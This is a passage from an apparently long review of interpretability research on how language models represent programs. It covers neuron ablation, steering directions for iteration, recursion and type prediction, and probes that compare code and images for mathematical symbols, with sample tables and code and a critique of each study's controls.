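| 315 random neurons | 42.7 | 53.7 | 48.2 | 32.9 | 42.7 |
| 12,087 shared neurons | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 12,087 random neurons | 14.6 | 16.5 | 21.3 | 8.0 | 12.4 |

The clearest result is for Go, where silencing just 315 neurons nearly eliminated the model's ability to write the language and left Python almost unchanged. Some harm was expected because the selection method favours neurons with a large effect on prediction, but its confinement mostly to Go is informative. The Python neurons are less specific, since silencing them harmed JavaScript almost as much as Python. In Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, silencing the Python neurons lowered the Python score from 76.8% to 43.9%, but silencing random neurons also lowered it, to 54.9%.

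The random control is noisy. In Llama, silencing 2,290 random neurons lowered the JavaScript score by 39%, but silencing twice as many lowered it by only 9%. Repeating each control with many random sets would show how much the results depend on which neurons are chosen.

The shared neurons are those that matter in all five languages. Llama solved nothing with them silenced, but this doesn't necessarily mean that models have a common store of programming concepts. Silencing the same number of random neurons lowered the score by 54% to 77%, depending on the language, so most of the collapse could come from the number of neurons lost rather than which ones. The rest could come from losing neurons that the model needs to produce any coherent text, in code or in English, since those would also matter in all five languages.

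To test for shared concepts, researchers would need to find a more selective effect. For example, removing certain neurons might impair the model's handling of loops in every programming language but not its handling of conditionals or English prose.

### Moving a strategy from one language to another

Christensen and colleagues tested a more specific claim in *LLMs program using Reusable and Composable Abstract Representations*. They argue that a model about to write a program separately represents what the program computes, its language, and its strategy, either iteration (repeating steps in a loop) or recursion (a function calling itself on a smaller problem).

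Their prompts describe a task and end with the same formatting instruction, such as a request to return only code. As the model processes this ending, it stores information there that it can consult while writing. To extract a strategy, they compared prompts that asked for iteration with otherwise matching ones that asked for recursion:

edit = average of (stored activity for iteration − stored activity for recursion)

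Researchers compute the edit from an average over several functions and languages, excluding the language being tested. To switch a recursive Ruby program to iteration, for example, they add the edit to the end of the Ruby prompt and block the model's attention to the words that specify recursion. The edit succeeds if the new program passes six tests and uses the new strategy.

The edits could switch strategies in the three large models tested, which came from the Gemma and Qwen families. They could also do so in RWKV-7, which carries a running memory forward instead of looking back at earlier tokens. The paper plots the success rates without giving the percentages. Changing function, language and strategy together was much harder, and the edits didn't work in Pythia, an older model with little training on code.

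In a related experiment, the researchers took the difference between the model's representations of a task such as "add the digits" and a modified version such as "add the digits and square the result", then added it to the representation of a prompt for a different task, such as multiplying the digits. The prompts used to compute the edit never shared a task, language or wording with the prompt being edited. The edit produced the intended program in 111 of 160 cases in RWKV-7, 88 in Qwen3.6-27B, and 71 and 48 in the two Gemma models. Random edits and edits for the wrong modification never did. Copied text is unlikely to explain the successful edits, because the intended program wasn't in the data used to compute them.

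Another result is less impressive than it looks. Researchers showed a model an invented function in one language, transplanted the stored activity into a prompt without the example, and asked for the function in another language. This worked in 93% to 100% of cases, depending on the model. However, they included only cases in which the model could already write the function from that stored activity with the example hidden. The transplant recreates nearly the same conditions, so it should nearly always succeed. In Qwen, only about half of all cases met this condition.

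The choice of models also limits the conclusions. The three large models were the best of 26 at working from the end of the prompt, and the same edits largely failed in Mistral-Small-3.2. Christensen and colleagues note that a model like this may hold the same information elsewhere.

### Java with traces of Haskell

When Christensen and colleagues took a strategy from only one language, the result was usually the program that the model would have written if asked for that strategy in words. Between very different languages, it sometimes wasn't. Haskell is a functional language without ordinary loops. When Gemma-4-31B received the "iteration" edit from Haskell, it wrote valid Java, but in a style closer to Haskell's. One of their examples adds up the squares of a number's digits. Translated into Python, the two versions look like this:

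```
# Asked for iteration in words
total = 0
while n > 0:
    total = total + (n % 10) ** 2
    n = n // 10

# With the state from Haskell
def add_up(n, total):
    if n == 0:
        return total
    return add_up(n // 10, total + (n % 10) ** 2)
```

(`n % 10` is the last digit of `n`, and `n // 10` removes it.)

Both versions keep a running total, but the second calls itself, so it is recursive even though the edit was meant to produce iteration. This makes sense in Haskell, where programmers often keep a running total by passing it from one call to the next. The stored activity apparently encodes how a Haskell programmer would carry out the task, not just an abstract choice between iteration and recursion. Christensen and colleagues therefore describe a strategy as a part shared across languages plus a correction for each language.

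Another experiment tested whether the stored activity is a copy of the code a model has read. With an example program in view, Gemma-4-31B repeated it exactly in 39 of 40 cases. With the example hidden, it still wrote a correct program in 31 cases, but never an exact copy of the example. RWKV-7, which has only its running memory to work from, reproduced the example exactly in 35 of 40 cases. So the larger Gemma model seems to keep what the function does without its exact text, while RWKV-7 can keep the text too.

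These experiments are good evidence that some models use representations that are partly independent of the programming language. However, most of the edits come from English descriptions of programs that the model hasn't written yet. They show a model turning a plan into code, whereas the hypothesis is about how a model represents what code does when it reads it.

### Steering type predictions

Lucchetti and Guha (2024), in *Understanding How CodeLLMs (Mis)Predict Types with Activation Steering*, intervened on models that were reading existing code. Their task was to fill in a missing type, as in this function:

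```
def palindrome(s: ___):
    return s[::-1] == s
```

Researchers took real Python and TypeScript files for which StarCoderBase, a code model, predicted the right type, such as `str` for a string. They edited each file without changing its behaviour until the model predicted the wrong type. In one case, renaming `config` to `__tmp0` made the model predict a type that didn't exist. They computed the steering direction as the average difference between the hidden states for the original and edited files, at the marker where the model fills in the missing type.

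They added this direction to five neighbouring layers as the smaller model, with 1 billion parameters, processed new Python files that it had got wrong. The percentages corrected were:

| Edit that misled the model | Direction from Python | Direction from TypeScript | Random direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rename types | 90 | 85 | 10 |
| Remove other type annotations | 48 | 38 | 20 |
| Rename variables | 24 | 24 | 17 |
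| All of these | 36 | 27 | 16 |

A direction computed from TypeScript worked almost as well in Python after types had been renamed. TypeProbe had found that a probe for types can transfer between languages. Here, changing the hidden states along a shared direction also changed the prediction.

It is less clear what the direction encodes. The same direction corrected many different types, so it can't simply encode "string" or "integer". Lucchetti and Guha conclude that it helps the model recognise the task as type prediction, and that the model then works out the type using a method common to both languages. A simpler explanation for the 90% is that the edits introduced unfamiliar names such as `Type0`, and the direction steers the model away from predicting them. Checking which wrong types the model had predicted would help decide between these explanations.

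Renaming variables is the edit most relevant to the hypothesis, because a model that represents what a variable does should be able to ignore its name. When variables were renamed, steering was only 7 points better than a random direction, and 9 points better in the larger, 7-billion-parameter version of the model. If the model had worked out the right type despite the new name, steering in this direction mostly failed to elicit it.

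### A direction for correct code

Steering directions depend on the pairs used to compute them. In *On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness*, Ribeiro, Abdulsattar and colleagues (2026) measured how much this matters for a property close to execution, whether a program does what its task requires. One of their two methods took the same average difference, here between the hidden states of correct and incorrect programs, and scored new programs by how far their hidden states pointed along it. They didn't intervene on the models.

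The test was to pick the correct program out of four, so guessing would succeed 25% of the time. On BigCodeBench, a set of tasks that use external software libraries, directions computed from other BigCodeBench problems succeeded 57% of the time on average across four models. Directions computed from problems written by a language model averaged 22%. The source of the pairs used to compute the directions accounted for 75% of the variation in accuracy on BigCodeBench, far more than the choice of model.

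Ribeiro and colleagues expected cleaner pairs of correct and incorrect programs to help, so they made each incorrect program by introducing a single fault into a correct one, for example by changing `a + b` to `a - b`. A direction computed from these pairs separated new pairs of the same kind with 83.3% accuracy, so hidden states reflect such small changes. But when used to pick the correct program from four independent attempts, the direction succeeded only 19.6% of the time, which is worse than guessing. It may have detected code that looks out of place, as an inserted fault often does, rather than code that gives the wrong result.

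Steering a model along this direction would leave the same ambiguity. A change in the output would show that the model uses some difference between the two groups of programs, but that difference might not be correctness.

### Does changing the structure change the result?

In the strongest form of the hypothesis, the model represents a program's structure, uses that representation to compute the program's states, and uses those states to give its answer. Each intervention so far tests at most one link in this chain. Wu and colleagues swapped names and values inside the hidden states of the small model trained on variable assignments. The swaps changed the model's answer as intended, but the programs had no nested structure to change. No known published experiment on code changes a model's representation of syntax and then checks its representation of execution.

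The nearest equivalent is in arithmetic. Yugeswardeenoo, Nukala and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting the Latent Structure of Operator Precedence in Language Models*, studied how Llama-3.2-3B handles expressions such as `3 + 4 * 5`. The answer is 23 because multiplication comes first, while working from left to right would give 35. A linear probe identified which operation comes first with 100% accuracy after the first layer's attention step. In 64% of the expressions that the model answered correctly, the intermediate result (here 20) became its top-ranked token at some point from layer 16 onwards. But a linear probe could also predict the intermediate result from just after the first layer, so these findings don't clearly show that the model represents the order of operations before the intermediate values.

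They then exchanged some of the numbers in the hidden states of `+` and `*`. In the examples they show, this made the model prefer the left-to-right answer, 35, which is the kind of effect the hypothesis predicts. The exchange didn't just swap the operators, since that would give `3 * 4 + 5`, which is 17. However, they chose which numbers to exchange by how much each one raised the score of the wrong answer, and a similar search might also produce an unrelated answer such as 42. They don't report how often the method works. They also didn't check whether the intermediate result changed from 20 to 7, so the exchange could have affected the answer without changing the calculation.

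A fuller version of the loop test from the first section could use two programs with different numbers, whose structure differs only in whether the last line is inside the loop:

```
x = 3                      x = 1
for i in range(3):         for i in range(4):
    pass                       pass
    x = x + i              x = x + i
```

As before, `x` ends at 6 in the left program and would end at 5 if the addition were outside the loop. In the right program, `x` ends at 4. An experimenter would first use labels from a parser, without using the program's result, to find the part of the early hidden states that encodes whether a line is inside a loop. The experimenter would then copy only that part from the last line of the right program into the last line of the left one, and read the value of `x` from later layers with a probe trained on unaltered programs.

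| Value in later layers | What it would suggest |
|---|---|
| 5 | The model computed the value from the altered structure |
| 4 | The patch carried over the other program's result |
| 6 | The model ignored the altered structure or had the original stored elsewhere |
| Anything else | The patch damaged the model |

The two programs need different starting numbers because otherwise a copied result would look the same as a recomputed one. The experiment would need many such pairs, all of which the model answers correctly before the change. The two programs should also use different variable names. *Filling in the Mechanisms* (2026) reports that interventions on English grammar had stronger effects when the subjects of the two sentences were both living or both non-living, so the effect of a grammatical patch can depend partly on the words.

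Patching an equally large random part of the hidden state would show how often 5 appears by accident. Another control is to repeat the whole procedure with random labels, as *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) does for natural language. The experimenter could also stop later tokens from attending to the original indentation, much as Christensen and colleagues hid their task descriptions, to reduce the chance that a 6 comes from a second copy of the structure.

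If a probe did find 5 in the later layers and the model also answered 5, one more intervention would test whether the answer depended on that represented value. The experimenter would leave the structure altered but restore the later representation of `x` to 6. If the answer also returned to 6, the structure must have affected it through the represented value. If the answer stayed at 5, the model would have used the structure in some other way, and the value the probe found would be a by-product.

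## Mathematical symbols in code and in images

In *GeoMathCode*, Zhang and colleagues also make a claim that doesn't depend on depth. They say the hidden states of code "contain more mathematical symbolic information" than those of the pictures the code draws, because their classifiers predicted which symbols appear in a maths problem somewhat better from the code than from the picture. This supports the narrower claim that a simple classifier finds the symbols more easily in the code, and even that may depend on how the researchers chose the labels.

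### How a picture becomes visual tokens

In Qwen3.5-9B, the model in this experiment, a separate network called a vision encoder turns a picture into lists of numbers that the language model can process. According to the configuration published by Alibaba's Qwen team, the encoder cuts the picture into squares of 16 by 16 pixels and processes them in 27 layers. It then merges each block of four squares into one list of 4,096 numbers, the same length as the hidden state of a text token. This list, called a visual token, represents a patch of 32 by 32 pixels.

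A plot of 640 by 480 pixels, the default size in the Python library Matplotlib, would become 20 × 15 = 300 visual tokens. The same 32 layers process the visual and text tokens as one sequence, so probes work on visual tokens in the same way as on text tokens.

*What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?* (Fan, Tong and colleagues, 2026) reports that in LLaVA-1.5 and similar models, about 40% of visual tokens are nearly the same whatever the picture. Removing them did no harm. The others already carried information about objects, colours and written text before they reached the language model's first layer. An average over all of a picture's visual tokens may therefore include many that carry no information about the picture.

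### Predicting the symbols

LaTeX is a notation for typesetting mathematics, in which `\frac{1}{2}` produces ½ and `\sqrt{3}` produces √3. Zhang and colleagues labelled each problem by the LaTeX commands in its formulas, so the labels describe the question rather than the code or the picture. They used eight commands: those for fractions, square roots, degree signs, triangles, angles, sines, arrows over letters (for vectors), and the large brace that groups the cases of a function or the equations in a system.

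They fed the code and the picture it draws into the model and pooled the hidden states of each, which means combining them into a single list, usually by averaging. They then trained three kinds of classifier on these lists. KNN relies on the nearest points and an SVM on a boundary between classes, as in their experiment on function calls. The third, a random forest, takes a vote among many decision trees, each of which sorts examples by a series of yes-or-no questions about single numbers. The accuracies were:

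| Layer | Classifier | Code, base model | Picture, base model | Code, fine-tuned | Picture, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | KNN | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.67 | 0.65 |
| 10 | SVM | 0.82 | 0.77 | 0.83 | 0.77 |
| 10 | Random forest | 0.69 | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.66 |
| 20 | KNN | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| 20 | SVM | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.83 | 0.78 |
| 20 | Random forest | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.66 |
| 32 | KNN | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.65 |
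| 32 | SVM | 0.83 | 0.75 | 0.84 | 0.75 |
| 32 | Random forest | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.65 |

Code does better than images in all 18 comparisons, by 5 to 9 points with the SVM, 1 to 6 with the random forest, and 1 to 3 with KNN. So problems that share a symbol are hardly more likely to be neighbours in the code space than in the image space, although a suitable boundary separates them better in the code space.

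If that boundary is flat, the symbols are more linearly recoverable from code. Zhang and colleagues probably used a linear SVM here, as they did for function calls. But they kept scikit-learn's default settings, so if they used its general-purpose SVM, the boundary would be curved.

Accuracy on code barely changes with depth, so it doesn't help determine whether representations become more abstract in later layers. Zhang and colleagues also conclude that fine-tuning improved the representation of mathematical expressions, but fine-tuning raised the SVM's accuracy on code by only 1 to 2 points. In the last layer, the random forest's gap between code and pictures grew from 1 point to 6, mainly because its accuracy on pictures fell.

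### Easier to read, or more information?

Running the code produces the picture, so the picture can't contain any information about the problem that the code lacks. The code also has names and comments that never appear in the picture. The claim that code "contains more" is therefore true almost by definition if it is about the code and pictures themselves. A classifier's accuracy can't settle whether it is also true of the model's hidden states, because accuracy depends on the form of the information as well as the amount.

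Suppose each hidden state has only two numbers, and each number is 1 or −1:

| Square root in the problem? | Hidden states for code | Hidden states for pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | (1, 1) or (1, −1) | (1, 1) or (−1, −1) |
| No | (−1, 1) or (−1, −1) | (1, −1) or (−1, 1) |

For code, the first number gives the answer, while for pictures the answer is yes whenever the two numbers are equal. Both pairs of numbers contain enough information to answer, but a linear classifier can get only three of the four picture states right. It scores 100% on code and, if the four picture states are equally common, 75% on pictures. KNN scores 100% on both because every new example exactly matches earlier ones.

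Information in real models can also change form without increasing. In *Virtual Encoders in Multimodal Transformers*, Ogata and Nakashima (2026) averaged the visual tokens after each layer and trained linear probes to recognise which of 31 concepts, such as a cow or a siren, a picture shows. Some of their models have no vision encoder and receive patches of the picture almost unprocessed. In one of these, Google's Gemma 4 12B, the probe was right 8.4% of the time at the input and 95.5% at layer 21, where guessing would give 3.2%. Probe accuracy also rose from below 25% to above 90% in EVE and Fuyu, two other models without an encoder.

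The layers had no other source of information about the picture, so they can't have added any. They rearranged the existing information until a linear probe could decode it. In Qwen3-VL, the probe reached 94.2% at the input because the model's vision encoder had already rearranged the information.

This makes it hard to compare code and pictures at the same layer. By layer 10 of Qwen3.5-9B, code has passed through 10 layers and a picture through 37, counting the encoder's. In Gemma 4 12B, a comparison at an early layer would put pictures at a disadvantage because the model would have only begun to process them.

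A different problem in late layers is that the model may no longer be using the visual tokens. Ogata and Nakashima added noise to Gemma's visual tokens at one layer at a time and asked the model whether the thing in the picture was alive. With noise at any layer up to 22, accuracy fell to about 64.5%, the same as always giving the more common answer. With noise at any layer from 24 onwards, accuracy was at least 95%, because other tokens had already taken up the information. In Chameleon, which turns pictures into discrete tokens from a fixed list, this transfer happened much earlier, at around layers 8 to 11.

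In *GeoMathCode*, the SVM's largest gaps (8 and 9 points) are at layer 32, the final layer. No later layer can use the visual tokens at that point, and models of this kind usually aren't trained to predict anything from them. The final hidden states of code, by contrast, are used to predict the next piece of code, which might well be `sqrt`. The gaps of 5 to 6 points at layers 10 and 20 are therefore better evidence of how the model represents pictures while later layers can still use them.

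### Labels that favour code

Since the labels come from text, code has an advantage that may have little to do with the model. Suppose a problem contains a square root and a degree sign, and the solution draws this figure:

```
plt.plot([0, np.sqrt(3)], [0, 1])
plt.text(0.4, 0.05, r"$30^\circ$")
```

The first line of code draws a segment that rises at 30°, and the second writes "30°" next to it. `sqrt` and `circ` appear in the code exactly as they do in the problem, so a classifier can find both labels by spelling. In the picture, the degree sign is only a few pixels wide, and the square root is visible only as a segment that ends about 1.73 units to the right, from which a careful observer could work out √3.

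Other drawings may omit the formula. The problems also cover algebra, calculus and statistics, where a drawing may show a fraction only as the height of a point, or a function defined by cases as a curve with a break in it. Some of the gap may therefore reflect which symbols the code drew rather than how the model represents pictures.

A classifier that only counts the words in the code would show how much of the 0.83 comes from spelling. A fairer experiment would also replace `np.sqrt(3)` with 1.732, remove comments and written labels, and test for a property that both the code and the picture specify, such as whether two lines meet at a right angle.

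If the question came before the code, the code's hidden states might also carry information from it, and a classifier could detect traces of the question's symbols even in code that doesn't use them. The paper doesn't say whether the question was present. Its description of feeding the code and pictures into the model suggests that each went in alone, but in the experiment on reasoning steps, the hidden states came from full solutions, which follow the question. Putting the same code after a different question would show how large this effect is. Even if the code went in alone, its comments and names could repeat the question's wording, since the model that wrote the code was given the question.

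Zhang and colleagues also don't report how common each symbol is, or how they treated problems with several symbols, such as one containing sin 30° = ½, so it is unclear what accuracy to expect without any information about the symbols. If one category made up 60% of the labels, always choosing it would give an accuracy of 0.60, and KNN's 0.63 to 0.70 would be only slightly better. They don't report a control task either.

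### Sampling error

The paper gives no error bars, but a rough estimate is possible. Zhang and colleagues don't say how many of the dataset's 1,000 test problems, if any, they used to test these classifiers, so 1,000 is one assumption. Another is 200, which would be the number left if they trained the classifiers on four fifths of the same set. For two accuracies *p*₁ and *p*₂, each measured on *n* separate problems, the standard error of the difference is

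√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)/*n* + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)/*n*)

With the base model's SVM accuracies at layer 10, 0.82 and 0.77, this gives:

| Assumed number of test problems | Standard error | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.8 points | ±3.5 points |
| 200 | 4.0 points | ±7.9 points |

A 5-point gap is therefore unlikely to be due to chance with 1,000 problems, but could easily be with 200. The gaps at layer 32 would just exceed the margin even with 200 problems. KNN's gaps are too small to distinguish from chance with either number of problems, since its margin is about 4 points even with 1,000.

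These margins are probably too wide, because both classifiers were presumably tested on the same problems and often made the same mistakes. If exactly one of the two was right on 15% of the problems, the margins would shrink to 2.4 and 5.3 points, so a 5-point gap on 200 problems would still be inconclusive. Code does better in all 18 comparisons, but this adds less evidence than it seems to, because a sample that happened to favour code would do so for every classifier and layer.

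### The same number in text and in a picture

The comparison is fairer when the picture shows the same symbols as the text. *Beyond the Readout* (Juan, Ferrando de las Morenas et al., 2026) gave Gemma 4 12B additions and subtractions such as 17 + 35, either as text or as a picture of the same characters. It tested the model with interventions rather than classifiers. For each format and operation, it looked for 22 directions in the 3,840-dimensional hidden state along which it could swap one run's answer for another's, at layer 43 of 48 and the last token before the answer.

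After the exchange, the model wrote the other run's full answer in 83% of addition cases and 86% of subtraction cases when the problems were text, and in 75% and 69% when they were pictures. The model therefore uses the information along these directions in both formats, though the exchange has a somewhat weaker effect with pictures.

The directions themselves differ. When Juan and colleagues used the directions from one format in the other, for the same operation, they recovered on average only 53.2% of the effect that each format's own directions had. They then looked for a simple correction:

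change in picture ≈ *α* × *Q* × change in text

where *Q* is a rotation and *α* is a single number that stretches or shrinks everything equally. For example, if going from 52 to 71 means moving 2 units along the first direction in text, it could mean moving 1.3 units along the second direction in pictures. With this correction they recovered 91.4% on sums that they hadn't used to find it. Rotation alone gave 71.8%, and random rotations had almost no effect. Ministral-3-14B, a model from another company, produced a similar overall pattern.

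The number is thus encoded in the same pattern in both formats but along different directions. The changes are smaller in pictures, since *α* from text to pictures was about 0.65. If mathematical symbols behave the same way, a classifier could do worse on pictures even if the model gets as much information from them as from text. A classifier trained separately on each format would learn the right directions for each, but the smaller differences between symbols would be harder to detect in pictures unless the unrelated variation shrank by the same amount.

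The experiment can't establish that this happens in Qwen3.5-9B. Juan and colleagues changed the hidden state at the last token, after the model had worked out the sum, rather than at the visual tokens that Zhang and colleagues pooled. Juan and colleagues also kept only sums the model answered correctly in both formats, which excludes pictures it misread.

Visual tokens seem to have their own directions in at least one model. In *Line of Sight*, Rajaram, Schwettmann and colleagues (2025) steered LLaVA-Next by adding a direction to all of a picture's visual tokens. When they added a direction computed from pictures of pizza, the model described a photograph of hay bales as a picnic. Directions derived from text worked no better than random ones. Rajaram and colleagues also found that the representations of text and pictures overlap more in deeper layers.

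### Giving a model the diagram, the code or both

The practical advantage of code, if it has one, should be visible in how well models solve problems. Guo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Where Outcomes Change*, tested this in August 2026 on MathVerse, a set of problems that each come in five versions, with more or less of the information in the text instead of the diagram. They gave models the diagram, a drawing program that Gemini 3.1 Pro had written for it, or both. Three smaller models also had to work from their own code with the diagram hidden. Average accuracy was, in per cent:

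| Model | Diagram | Gemini's code | Both | Own code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3.5-8B | 45.5 | 47.0 | 63.9 | 33.4 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 49.4 | 51.2 | 60.6 | 34.6 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 79.9 | 46.8 | 85.4 | 35.1 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 88.2 | 87.9 | 92.6 | – |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 87.9 | 86.3 | 91.1 | – |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92.3 | 89.1 | 93.0 | – |

Qwen3.5-9B, the model from the symbol experiment, did far better with the diagram than with the code. Code evidently isn't the better input just because symbols are easier to read from it. However, its score of 46.8% with code is suspiciously low, because the older Qwen2.5-VL-7B reached 51.2% with the same kind of input. Qwen3.5-9B may have had trouble with the format as well as with missing information.

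All six models did best when given both the diagram and the code describing it. The gain over the diagram alone ranged from 0.7 points for the strongest model to 18.4 for the weakest. Code that describes a diagram can't contain more information about it than the diagram does, so the weaker models probably benefited from having the same information in a form they could read more reliably. This is the clearest evidence that the form of the information matters in practice, though it supports adding code to a picture rather than replacing the picture.

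The models' own code was less useful, by 11.7 to 16.6 points. Guo and colleagues also prompted Qwen3-VL-8B to write programs for 100 diagrams, and the programs covered only 55% of the visible facts, such as which points a line connects. After they trained the model to write code and reason with it, coverage was 80%.

That training raised the model's average accuracy on nine sets of geometry problems from 68.0% to 76.0%, whereas prompting alone to use the same format lowered it to 49.3%. The main comparison does not include an equally trained model that reasons without code, so it is unclear how much of the improvement is due to the code.

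### Solving problems without writing code

Zhang and colleagues did compare solutions with and without code. The percentages of correct answers were:

| Model | With code | Without code |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 32 | 33 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, fine-tuned | 48 | 48 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, fine-tuned | 55 | 54 |

Each of the three models had the same score for written reasoning with and without code. On 1,000 problems, the difference between two such percentages has a margin of error of up to about 4 points, so writing code could still help or hurt slightly. The paper doesn't specify whether the models without code were trained separately. If they were the same fine-tuned models, they might have learned something useful from the code in their training data even though they no longer wrote any.

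Zhang and colleagues conclude that the models rely on written reasoning for their answers and that the code is mainly an additional output. This makes sense because the labels record symbols that are already in the question. The model can refer to the question while it reasons, so it does not need a second copy of the symbols in the hidden states of the code to answer. The copy may still be useful for drawing, because a program that draws a 30° angle must specify that angle.

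To test both possibilities, an experimenter could remove from the code's hidden states the directions that the SVM uses to detect angles, for example, and then let the model continue. If later lines of code drew the wrong angles but the answers stayed the same, the model would be using this information only for its drawings. Removing the same number of random directions would serve as the control.

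Code or pictures could improve the answers if they added something the question lacks, such as an extra line that makes a proof easier. In *Thinking with Constructions*, Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave a model the correct extra lines for a set of problems. Its accuracy was 23.7% without the lines, 24.2% with the lines described in words, 23.3% with them drawn, and 24.9% with both. If the test used all 6,523 questions in their collection, the margin of error for these differences is about 1.5 points, so none of the three kinds of help is clearly better than no help.

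Dong, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Generation and Accuracy*, found larger effects on 600 problems that require such lines. Qwen3-VL-8B solved 43.0% with the original diagram and 46.0% with a correct extra diagram. When it had to decide on the lines itself and have an image editor draw them, it solved only 36.0%. Of the three systems they tested in this way, only the strongest, GPT-5.4 with OpenAI's image generator, did better with its own diagrams (71.6%) than without them (69.8%).
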